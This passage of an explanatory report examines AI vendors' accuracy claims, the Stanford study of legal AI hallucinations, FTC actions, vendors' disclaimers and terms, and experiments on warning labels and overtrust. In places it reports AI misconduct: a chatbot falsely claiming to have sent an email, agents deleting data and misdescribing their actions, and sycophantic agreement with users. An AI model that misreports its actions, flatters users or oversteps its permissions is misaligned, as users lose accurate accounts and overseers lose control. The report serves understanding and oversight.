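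Westlaw's tool also wrote longer answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement was enough for an answer to count as a hallucination. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's, with its errors per word unchanged, its hallucination rate would have been about 26%. Length might therefore explain around half of the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates.

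Many of the errors were misreadings of real documents. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided in one case, and claimed that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do. The researchers found reasoning errors in 61% of the tool's hallucinated answers, often when the search had returned relevant documents.

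LexisNexis could still defend its "hallucination-free" slogan as literally true. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real case in which another judge had written the opinion. The citation was real and its link worked, so it was hallucination-free in the narrowest sense. The researchers argue that a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would pass the same test. They also cite a report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025 before that year began.

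### What the companies replied

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters said the researchers should have tested AI-Assisted Research, according to Lerner in Law360 Pulse. The journalist who recorded the "nearly zero" remark complained in LawNext (2024) that the remark was about AI-Assisted Research, which the study hadn't tested. Both were right, but Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the tool. After the criticism it gave the researchers access, and the tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as the others.

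Thomson Reuters then said its own tests showed accuracy of about 90% "based on how our customers use it". It said two lawyers graded each answer and a senior lawyer settled disagreements. Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, suggested the study included types of question the company rarely or never sees. He also pointed out that the tool's homepage had warned of occasional inaccuracies since its launch.

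This is a reasonable objection to using 33% as an everyday error rate, and Magesh and colleagues concede that they deliberately made their questions difficult. They wanted to know whether searching had solved hallucination, and a hard test can show that it hadn't. Even if the company's own figure of 90% accuracy is right, lawyers still need to check the answers. If errors are independent, a lawyer who asks 20 questions has an 88% chance of getting at least one inaccurate answer. Outsiders also couldn't inspect the test that produced the 90% figure.

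LexisNexis said that nobody had contacted it before the Stanford study and that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate (Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024)). It then used the study to advertise Lexis+ AI, saying in a post that the tool gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of its rival's product, which was true of Ask Practical Law AI. In the same post, the company said it promised "not perfection", only that linked citations were hallucination-free.

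### What has changed since 2024

The wording on legal AI vendors' websites has changed. Damien Charlotin, who runs the database of invented citations, compared old and current versions of the sites for LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*. A LexisNexis blog post once had "Hallucination-Free" in its title. It is now called *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (Wellen, 2024) and describes the citations as "verified and reliable", though its web address still contains the old phrase. By August 2025, LexisNexis (2025) was telling users to vet every linked citation before using it in legal work.

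Charlotin found a more mixed record than he had expected. He had thought that vendors in general once promised perfection and then retreated, but he found little sign that Harvey, one of the earliest legal AI companies, had ever made such a promise, and Harvey had published its own hallucination rates. Thomson Reuters had claimed that its tool avoided hallucinations, but had told lawyers in the same article to check sources.

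The tools have changed too, and Charlotin thinks it foolish to cite the 2024 rates against today's products. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 research questions collected in July 2025. Three specialist tools and ChatGPT were each accurate 78–81% of the time. On a measure that combined accuracy, sources and presentation, the AI products scored 74–78%, while a group of practising lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. The specialist tools' main advantage over ChatGPT was that they cited better sources.

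These results don't directly update the Stanford figures, because the test didn't include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. Vals AI tests products only with the vendor's permission and lets vendors withdraw before publication. Some vendors had signed up for legal research in an earlier round but chose not to take part in this one. Companies that expect a poor score have a reason to withdraw, so the published scores are probably higher than the market as a whole would get.

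In April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, a tool marketed as not making up facts. According to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), the brief cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. Checking only that the cases existed would not have caught these errors.

### How to read a percentage

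An advertised percentage depends on what the company measured, on which cases, and against what. OpenAI's page for business customers reports that Astra "produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT‑5.6 Sol" on an internal test. The test covered difficult situations in which an agent might expose confidential information, share a dashboard too widely or delete data. The figure is a relative reduction:

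reduction = 1 − (new model's rate ÷ old model's rate)

The page doesn't give the failure rate for Sol or Astra. Astra's could be about 10%, if Sol failed in 90% of the test cases, or about 0.1%, if Sol failed in 1%. Sol can't have failed in more than 100% of cases, so the claim implies only that Astra failed in at most 11%. A company deciding whether to give Astra access to its accounts needs to know Astra's actual failure rate and how similar its own tasks are to the test cases.

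OpenAI also reports on the page that Astra produced unintended outcomes 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's rate was therefore 11% of Sol's and 25.3% of Fable's. OpenAI doesn't mention that, by these figures, its previous model, Sol, produced unintended outcomes about 2.3 times as often as Fable.

A comparison can also mislead when both figures are accurate. News reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, with Sol's 7.8%, but the two models had used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning and compacted long sessions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number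 came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW itself had published the faulty comparison, and calls the like-for-like comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%, "an enormous jump".

OpenAI has a good argument for the second harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which OpenAI published before Astra's launch, showed that Sol also did far better when it could keep its reasoning. Customers who use a product with those settings should care more about the higher score. But the comparison must then use the same settings for both models. If Sol's 7.8% also tripled, the scores would be 99.9% and about 23%.

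An advertisement that says a tool saves "up to" a certain amount of time states the largest saving, not the typical one. LexisNexis advertised that users in a November 2023 survey reported saving "up to 11 hours per week" with Lexis+ AI. This would be true even if one user in a hundred reported saving 11 hours and the other 99 reported saving one hour each, an average of 1.1 hours. The respondents were customers trying a preview version, and they estimated their own savings.

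### What regulators have done

US advertising law generally lets companies make boasts that no reasonable buyer would take as statements of fact, and calling an AI tool the "smartest" probably qualifies. But a number is a factual claim, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects companies to have reliable evidence for such claims before making them.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate and said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the model had been trained to classify only academic writing. A detector could be 98 percent accurate on student essays and still be useless to an editor checking blog posts. The FTC's final order, from August 2025, bans Workado from making claims about its detectors' effectiveness without evidence and requires it to notify customers,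 according to *FTC Issues Final Order Against AI Developer Over False Accuracy Claims* (Goodman and Metrey, 2025).

In the best-known case about hallucinations, the attorney general of Texas settled in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general's office said was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates such figures. This remedy is useful because a hospital can learn almost nothing from the rate until it knows which errors the company counts as severe.

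Holland & Knight (2026) describe a "dual approach" in which the FTC now takes less action over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false claims about them. Most of the claims it has pursued in 2026 were not about accuracy. In March, for example, it settled with Air AI, which sold a customer service app, over promises about earnings and refunds (Mealey's *FTC, AirAI Entities Reach Agreement Over Misrepresentation Claims* (2026)). The judgment was for $18 million, but AI Law Wiki reports that the operators have to pay only $50,000 because they couldn't afford the rest.

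In May the FTC acted against Cox Media Group and others over an advertising service. Gordon and Lawrence (2026) explain in *FTC Settlement Highlights Risks of Deceptive AI Marketing Claims* that Cox wanted customers to believe it could target adverts using what people said near their devices. The proposed orders forbid misrepresentations about the service's features and its use of voice data, according to DLA Piper (2026). Cox's claim was that it had a capability at all, which is easier to disprove than a claim about how often a chatbot is right.

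On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the statement concerns developers who alter a model's output in response to state laws, so it isn't mainly about exaggerated advertising. None of these cases involved a leading general-purpose chatbot, and a company that has followed them may well conclude that it is safer to advertise a product as "PhD-level" than as "98% accurate".

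### Boasts that came true and warnings from executives

Some of the boldest claims have held up well. In July 2026, less than a year after Altman compared GPT-5 to an expert with a doctorate, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Few people with doctorates ever achieve anything comparable. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. A customer who dismissed all such claims as hype in 2025 would have badly underestimated how capable later models would be.

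These successes are better evidence that AI tools are highly capable than that they are dependable, although "expert" suggests both. Customers may take ability as proof of dependability, as Vafa and colleagues' research would predict, but the leading models still fell short of Epoch's standard on whole pieces of work.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told The Verge that he expected people to use ChatGPT as "a second opinion" rather than their main source of fact. He said OpenAI would keep advising users to double-check answers until ChatGPT was "provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains". Indian newspapers carried an agency story about the interview ten days after the GPT-5 launch. The story, published by New Kerala as *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source*, adds that GPT-5 still gave wrong answers about 10% of the time, but doesn't say on which questions.

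Turley's advice and Altman's comparison don't strictly contradict each other, since people get second opinions from experts, but they lead to different habits. Someone who thinks they have just spoken to an expert in every subject has little reason to look anything up. The BBC put Altman's phrase, "PhD level", in its headline.

### Whether presentation changes what people do

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* is the closest experiment to a test of how marketing affects users' trust in AI tools and their checking of the output. In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that explained LLMs as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far LLMs possess each of 40 mental capacities.

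The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Viewers gave higher ratings for emotional capacities (2.15 versus 1.62) and for cognitive ones such as knowing and remembering (5.00 versus 4.47), but not for bodily ones such as feeling tired. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers were drawing their own conclusions about the others.

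They did not trust LLMs more as a result. Trust in LLMs' output was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31). If this carries over to advertising, a plain promise of usefulness may raise trust more than human-sounding language does.

In August 2025 the researchers ran a follow-up with another 604 people. About a quarter saw no video, and the rest saw one of the same three. All answered eight obscure factual questions with the help of a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants in every group gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time.

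The machine video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself. In those cases, people who had watched it agreed with Theta 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all participants. When Theta's answers were consistent, they agreed slightly more than average. The video did what a useful explanation should do by making people more careful when they could see a reason to be, but a consistent wrong answer gave them no such reason.

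The videos differed from advertisements, though, because they came from no company and made no promises about accuracy. They also shared a narrator and most of their content. Participants saw one video once, whereas real customers see many conflicting messages over months. Using Theta also seemed to weaken the companion video's effect on beliefs about cognitive capacities, so experience with a faulty product may undo some of its marketing's influence.

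There is no direct evidence that advertising causes overreliance, but there are individual stories. Charlotin describes a litigant who quoted LexisNexis's hallucination-free promise to a court to explain why they had relied on Lexis+ AI, and whose attorney was later fined $3,500. Another lawyer said the makers of a drafting tool called Eve had assured his firm that it had safeguards to minimise hallucinations. Both had a motive to blame the seller, and neither story shows whether they would have checked their citations without the marketing.

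A proper test of whether advertising makes users overtrust AI tools would show real advertisements to some new users, chosen at random, and record for several weeks how often each group opened sources or corrected mistakes. It would need to include errors that users could find, because a group that checks less may have a better product or easier questions. AI companies are well placed to run the test, since they control what new users see and can log which links they open.

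## What vendors' documentation says about the limits

The companies that advertise AI tools as expert and dependable also publish warnings about them in a short notice beside the chat box, on help pages, in the terms of use and in technical documentation for developers. Almost every user sees the notice, but it contains very little information. Some of the most useful warnings are in the developer documentation.

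### The notice and the help pages

Every Gemini conversation has a permanent footnote, "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it", according to BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini*. ChatGPT and Claude have had similar one-line notices. Users can't tell from such a notice which answers to check, because it is the same under every answer. At best, it makes them less confident in right and wrong answers alike.

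Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry in a collection of design examples, uses Gemini's notice to illustrate the guideline "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do". This is a generous reading, since the notice makes clear only that Gemini can fail. Microsoft adds that measures against overreliance can backfire and that designers should test them with real users.

Help pages go into more detail. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists typical errors, including wrong dates, invented quotations and references to sources that don't exist. Under "Confidence isn't reliability", OpenAI explains that the model may express high confidence in a wrong answer. It also tells users they can check whether ChatGPT can search the web by looking for an icon in the input bar or cited sources in the reply. A lawyer who had read such a page before using ChatGPT for research would have known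 that it can make up citations.

OpenAI also advises people to use ChatGPT "as a first draft, not a final source". This works well for an essay, which the user will probably revise anyway, but less well for a question about how many tablets to take. That answer doesn't look like a draft, and the user can improve it only by checking another source.

Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* warns that Claude can write things that "might look correct but are very mistaken". It recommends opening the web pages that Claude cites, since they may contain context that Claude left out. Anthropic's *Claude is producing links that don’t work* describes another error, in which Claude claims to have sent an email or created a document without having any tool to do so. Few people would expect this kind of error from a warning that a chatbot "can make mistakes".

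Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, for example when someone asks how Google trained it or how it cites sources. This warning would have helped people who asked an agent why it deleted their files. A 2025 version of Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ* is blunter than the footnote, stating that Gemini "will make mistakes". The same answer advises readers to talk to a trusted adult if something doesn't seem right, so Google apparently wrote it for teenagers.

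The titles of Anthropic's two help pages are complaints that a customer would type into a search box after catching Claude in an error. This suggests that the pages' readers have already noticed an error, since anyone who hasn't has no reason to search for them.

### The terms of use

In its *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, OpenAI writes that it is constantly working to make its services more accurate, but that output may be wrong "given the probabilistic nature of machine learning". Users must check output for accuracy before using or sharing it. The terms also forbid using output about someone in ways that could affect them legally or materially, for example to decide on their job, insurance or medical care.

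Read literally, that last rule forbids a father to use ChatGPT's answer to decide whether his daughter needs a doctor. OpenAI probably had employers and insurers in mind. But one in five American adults uses chatbots for medical advice, and the notice beside the chat box doesn't mention the rule.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, effective from 8 October 2025, warn that answers may be inaccurate "even if they appear accurate because of their level of detail or specificity". Participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues made a very similar mistake to the one this warning describes. They had more confidence in longer explanations, even though these were no better a guide to the right answer.

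An earlier version of Anthropic's clause covered only outputs. The current one adds "Actions", which are things Claude does on a user's behalf, such as operating software. Under the current clause, users should not rely on either "without independently confirming their accuracy". That is clear enough for a written answer, but for an action it could mean approving each command before it runs or inspecting the results afterwards, which is of little use if the action deleted something.

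Microsoft (2025) rewrote its terms for the consumer version of Copilot in October 2025, partly to make them clearer. The terms begin by welcoming the user to "your personal AI companion" and later state that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." But they also set rules for shopping through Copilot and for tasks it carries out at the user's request. Microsoft also tells people to check information before they make decisions or act, which makes sense only if some of them use Copilot for more than entertainment.

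The statement that Copilot is for entertainment goes back to Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*, written for an early version of the chatbot. Those terms also told people not to use it "for advice of any kind", which by 2025 had become "important advice". In April 2026, after Reddit users had noticed the entertainment line, Microsoft denied that Copilot was only for entertainment (Windows Latest, *Microsoft denies Copilot is only for entertainment purpose*, 2026) and agreed that the wording needed updating (ITPro, *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms*). Microsoft had kept some form of the line for about three years, which suggests that hardly anyone reads these documents and that even some of the people responsible for them may not.

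The Copilot terms generally don't apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that many employers buy, so someone who uses one at work and the other at home is using them under different contracts. Microsoft also revises the business contract often. Its *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists revisions in May, July, August and November 2026 to the language on responsible use of AI services. Microsoft calls two of these revisions minor.

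### The documentation for developers

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, part of the Claude Code documentation, explains how to write the instruction files that the agent loads at the start of each session. Anthropic calls these files "context, not enforced configuration" and writes that there is "no guarantee of strict compliance". If two instructions contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. Anthropic recommends keeping each file under 200 lines because Claude follows longer files less well.

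Anthropic directs users to hooks to block an action regardless of what the model decides. Organisations can also forbid particular tools, commands or file paths in a settings file that their IT staff control, or require the agent to run in a sandbox. Anthropic's wording distinguishes an instruction from an enforced control more plainly than any of the notices, help pages or terms above.

Even so, a careful reader could misunderstand parts of the page. Anthropic lets organisations put written instructions in the same settings file as the enforced rules. Its example includes "Never push directly to main", which tells the agent not to send changes straight to the main version of the code. An administrator who saw that line among the settings could easily think the software enforces it, but it is only context for the model. Anthropic also writes that organisation-wide instructions "always apply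 regardless of individual settings". This means users can't stop the software from loading the instructions, but the model may still fail to follow them.

The page also has a table of what to enforce through settings and what to put in an instruction file. Anthropic puts "data handling and compliance reminders" in the instruction file. "Reminders" is the right word for them, but they aren't enough for a company that has to keep patient records private.

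In *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for people who build products with Claude, Anthropic warns that even the most advanced models can produce false statements, and adds that explicitly allowing Claude to say "I don't know" can drastically reduce them. Ordinary chatbot users could include the same instruction in their prompts, but they have little reason to open a developer's guide.

System cards contain even more detail, including failure rates on particular tests and warnings about how far the results apply. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Terms of (Ab)Use* that such documents could help people judge a service, but think it is unrealistic to expect ordinary consumers to use them.

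| Where | Company and date | What users learn | How the company presents the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Google, undated | Gemini can make mistakes | Duty to check |
| Help page | OpenAI, undated | Kinds of error, and that confidence isn't reliability | Inherent ("like any language model"), with a duty to check |
| Help page | Anthropic, undated | Convincing quotations may be baseless | A result of "current limitations", with a duty to check |
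| Help page | Google, undated | Gemini may misdescribe how it works | One of the "limitations of LLMs", with a duty to check |
| Help page | Google, 2025 | Gemini will make mistakes | A defect that is getting better, with a duty to check |
| Terms | OpenAI, January 2026 | Output may misstate facts | Inherent, under improvement, and the user's duty to check |
| Terms | Anthropic, October 2025 | Detail can make errors look accurate; actions may go wrong | Under improvement, with a duty to check |
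| Terms | Microsoft, October 2025 | Copilot may be wrong and is "for entertainment purposes only" | Mostly the user's duty and risk |
| Developer documentation | Anthropic, undated | Written instructions are not enforced | Inherent in written instructions, with enforced alternatives |
| Developer documentation | Anthropic, undated | Permission to say "I don't know" reduces errors | Common to all models, but reducible |

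### Which explanation of the errors is right

Research by Kalai and colleagues partly supports the companies that describe errors as inherent. A model that learns from text will get some arbitrary facts wrong even if every sentence in the text is true. OpenAI's phrase "like any language model" is a fair summary of this.

The phrase "probabilistic nature" is less helpful because it could suggest that errors come from choosing tokens at random. Removing that randomness would make the answers consistent without making them correct. The phrase is accurate only if readers take it to mean that the model learned from statistical patterns, and few people without some background would read it that way.

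In OpenAI's research, Kalai and colleagues dispute that hallucination is inevitable, since a system can decline to answer. How often it does so depends partly on developers' choices. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* nonetheless presents the research as showing that a chatbot must always make things up.

Companies that describe errors as a defect they are still fixing are partly right, because newer models are much more reliable. But "still improving" misleads users who take it to mean that the remaining errors are small or will soon be gone. A model can improve a lot on average and still be unreliable about obscure facts.

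Some of the companies' explanations could reinforce the idea that a chatbot looks up its answers. In the training page *Responsible and safe use of AI* (April 2026), OpenAI explains that ChatGPT learned from data that may be outdated or inaccurate. Anthropic gives old training data as its first example of why Claude goes wrong. Both points are true, but they would also be true of an old encyclopaedia. A reader might wrongly conclude that questions about history are safe, when a model without search is likely to make mistakes about a little-known person who died a century ago.

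Research on hallucination can't confirm or refute the advice to check a model's answers, because that advice doesn't explain how the model works. In research on readers, however, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them, so they need an outside source. Documents that name a place to look, such as the cited web pages, are therefore more useful than those that only tell users to use their judgment.

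Anthropic's account of written instructions agrees well with the tests of how models follow rules. Better training can make models break instructions less often, but an instruction file still can't enforce a rule the way a permission setting can.

### What the terms do in law

The main legal effect of terms of use is to determine who pays when something goes wrong. OpenAI provides its services "as is", doesn't promise that they will be accurate, and says any use of output is at the user's "sole risk". It limits its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's limit is similar but counts only the previous six months. The limits are $240 and $120 for someone who pays $20 a month, and $100 each for someone who pays nothing, all far less than a company would lose if its database were destroyed.

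Anthropic and Microsoft also require individual users to indemnify them, which means covering certain claims other people bring because of how the user used the product. OpenAI requires this only of businesses and organisations. OpenAI also requires most disputes to go to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of creating an account, and it forbids class actions, though users can still go to a small claims court.

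OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that the law in some places doesn't allow certain disclaimers, and OpenAI has separate terms for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Pandit and colleagues studied the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat as they stood on 6 November 2025, from the point of view of a consumer in the EU. Two people separately answered 59 questions about each company's terms, then settled their disagreements with an adjudicator.

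None of the six companies gave any assurance of accuracy, even to paying customers. All of them made users solely responsible for output, and none explained how users could meet that responsibility. Unlike the others, DeepSeek applied only Chinese law, wherever the customer lives. Its "as is" disclaimer was also the only one that didn't mention that local law might restrict it.

Pandit and colleagues argue that terms that make users liable for a chatbot's output may be unfair under EU law. A directive on consumer contracts treats a term as unfair if it is contrary to good faith and causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. They point out that the output depends on the company's model and system prompt as well as on what the user types, so the user is liable for something the company largely controls. This argument is strong for a user who unknowingly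 receives defamatory or copied text, but weaker for one who was told to check a fact and chose not to. No court ruling supports it yet, and the researchers note that it isn't settled how consumer law treats the advertised uses of a general-purpose chatbot.

A contract between a user and an AI company also doesn't settle what a business owes customers who use its chatbot. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow requests after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated this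 policy correctly.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot, as if the chatbot were responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

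The ruling shows that when a business's own chatbot misstates its policy, the business can't count on the defence that the customer should have checked. But the tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The ruling also doesn't establish whether the chatbot was a language model, or what would have happened if a clear warning had appeared beside the answer. It is much weaker evidence about cases where a ChatGPT user has agreed to check the output.

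AI companies try to pass warnings to users through their business customers. Anthropic's contract requires these customers to tell their users not to rely on the AI's factual claims without checking them, because they may be false or misleading. An airline that used Claude under those terms would have to warn passengers about the answers its website's chatbot gives. The warning would be honest, but passengers might reasonably wonder why the airline offers the chatbot at all.

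### Fewer warnings in the answers

Companies have kept or extended the warnings in their contracts, but chatbots have almost stopped including medical disclaimers, which say that the AI is not qualified to give medical advice. In *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images to models released since 2022 and counted how often the responses included such a disclaimer.

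The share of responses to the questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025, or from about 130 disclaimers to about five on a set of 500 questions. For the images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

The study didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer by itself, so the fall doesn't show that chatbots stopped recommending doctors. It also counted only what the models wrote, so a permanent notice beside the chat box would not have affected the figures. Models that read the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers, so some of the missing warnings may have been less necessary. But a warning in an answer about chest pain reaches the user when it matters, unlike a clause in the vendor's terms. The count doesn't include models released after 2025.

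Vendors' contracts, unlike their chatbots' answers, are at least as cautious as before. Anthropic extended its warning about its AI's answers to cover the AI's actions too. After criticism of its AI services' accuracy, Microsoft added a sentence to its general services agreement saying they are not substitutes for professional advice (TechRadar's *Microsoft alters terms of service*). OpenAI still advises people to consult a qualified expert about important legal, medical and financial decisions. A user who reads only the chatbots' answers could think the companies had become more confident about medical questions.

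### Candid documents or shifted responsibility

There is a good case that the companies are candid and that users don't read what they publish. OpenAI openly describes fabricated references, and Anthropic tells customers that its agent may not follow their instructions. A company that wanted to hide these problems would not publish such pages. Broad disclaimers are also not unique to AI. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that many of the problems they found also occur in the terms of other online services.

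The other reading is that the documents move responsibility to users while the products encourage them to rely on the answers. The best evidence for this is the duty to check answers, because almost nobody could meet it in full. If someone asks a chatbot 20 questions a day and takes three minutes to check each answer, following Anthropic's terms to the letter would take an hour a day, and for most questions the possible harm from an error would not justify the effort. Spreadsheet companies also disclaim warranties, but they don't expect customers to check every calculation by hand.

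If a company requires checks that it knows people won't make, the rule mainly helps to decide who is to blame for errors. Telling users which answers need checking would be more useful, but none of the notices, help pages or terms gives an error rate for any kind of question. The companies publish error rates on launch pages and in system cards, usually for tests that few users would recognise.

The help pages and developer documentation seem more like candid disclosure, and the terms more like legal protection. A company can have both motives, since its engineers and lawyers may write for different purposes. But "people don't read the documentation" is a weak excuse, because the companies decide what appears on the screen. OpenAI could show its help-page sentence about confidence and reliability when ChatGPT answers a medical question without searching, though the warning might not change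 what people do.

Business customers sometimes get more practical advice. In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. He added that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Companies can also limit what an agent can reach and keep records of what it does, as they do with insiders.

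This agrees with Anthropic's distinction between context and enforcement, and it gives companies a specific step to take. People using the consumer version of Copilot at home have no IT department to set those limits, but Microsoft's October 2025 terms make them "solely responsible" for any actions they ask Copilot to take and for the consequences.

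## What warnings, design and teaching do to overtrust

A warning that an AI can make mistakes improves judgment only if it increases people's rejection of wrong answers more than their rejection of right ones. A good experiment therefore has to include both right and wrong answers, because a drop in overall trust isn't enough to show that the warning works.

### General warnings

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, asked 419 people in the US to rate the accuracy of 18 answers from GPT-3.5. Six were true, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained blatant ones. One subtle fabrication changed "white" to a "pale violet hue". With every answer, about half of the participants saw a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

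The warning left the average rating of true answers at about 4.0 out of 5, but lowered the rating of subtly false answers from 3.29 to 3.13 and of blatantly false ones from 2.56 to 2.30. People who saw the warning recognised 32% of the subtle fabrications and 57% of the blatant ones, compared with 25% and 48% for those who didn't. The warning improved judgment, but people still missed about two-thirds of the subtle fabrications. It may help less in ordinary use, where nobody asks users to rate accuracy and a wrong date is harder to notice than a violet hue.

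Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, studied whether people followed advice from GPT-4o. They gave 400 Americans two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. Participants answered each question, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The advice on the logic questions was wrong half the time.

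One group saw the advice as GPT-4o wrote it. The second group's advice ended with a disclaimer telling them to verify it, and the third group's advice had the uncertain words highlighted. The fourth group saw the reasoning but had to work out the final answer themselves. The table covers the logic questions where the advice differed from a participant's first answer.

| Version of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
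|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% |

The disclaimer was the only version that clearly helped people tell good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. That result, at p = 0.04, could easily be chance, because Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of the ratio of right to wrong advice followed, across the two tasks and several ways of counting. The disclaimer also didn't significantly improve the accuracy of people's final answers.

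*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) found no effect from the warning in a trial with 186 medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses for each of three cases, then read an argument for the other diagnosis that the researchers attributed to ChatGPT. They switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

But the title overstates the result. The researchers had made the cases ambiguous, so switching was neither right nor wrong. The students gave the advice only about half the weight that people in earlier studies gave to advisers, so there was little trust for a warning to reduce. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that the warning halved or doubled the odds of a switch.

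A warning can also change people's opinion of a chatbot more than their use of its advice. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested labels for sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter and agree with users. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take the user's side. The banner above the chat had four versions. One gave no warning, one said only that the chatbot was AI, one warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one added to that warning that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

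Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels slightly lowered trust in the chatbot's performance, by 0.11 standard deviations. They also lowered people's belief that they had been in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, but these effects were not statistically significant. Because the effects on trust and belief are nearly the same size, this belief measure gives only weak evidence that labels change how people see a chatbot but not how much it influences them. The evidence is stronger for willingness to apologise or make amends, which the strongest label left almost unchanged.

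Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, Spearing and colleagues made people more sceptical of AI as a source, but this did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. More specific information worked better. When Cabrera and colleagues described where an AI system tended to fail, people caught more of its errors in three kinds of task.

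A general warning can help readers who already know enough to spot a mistake once they look for one. Everyone else would learn what to check from a more specific notice, such as one saying that a chatbot often gets page numbers wrong. These experiments were all short, and Bo and colleagues note that people may learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

### Checking tools and added steps

Liao and Sundar tested whether a way to check answers could counteract the effect of a chatbot's conversational manner. They told 477 participants they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, according to Penn State's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). Each participant sent the assistant a prepared prompt and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found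 this information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

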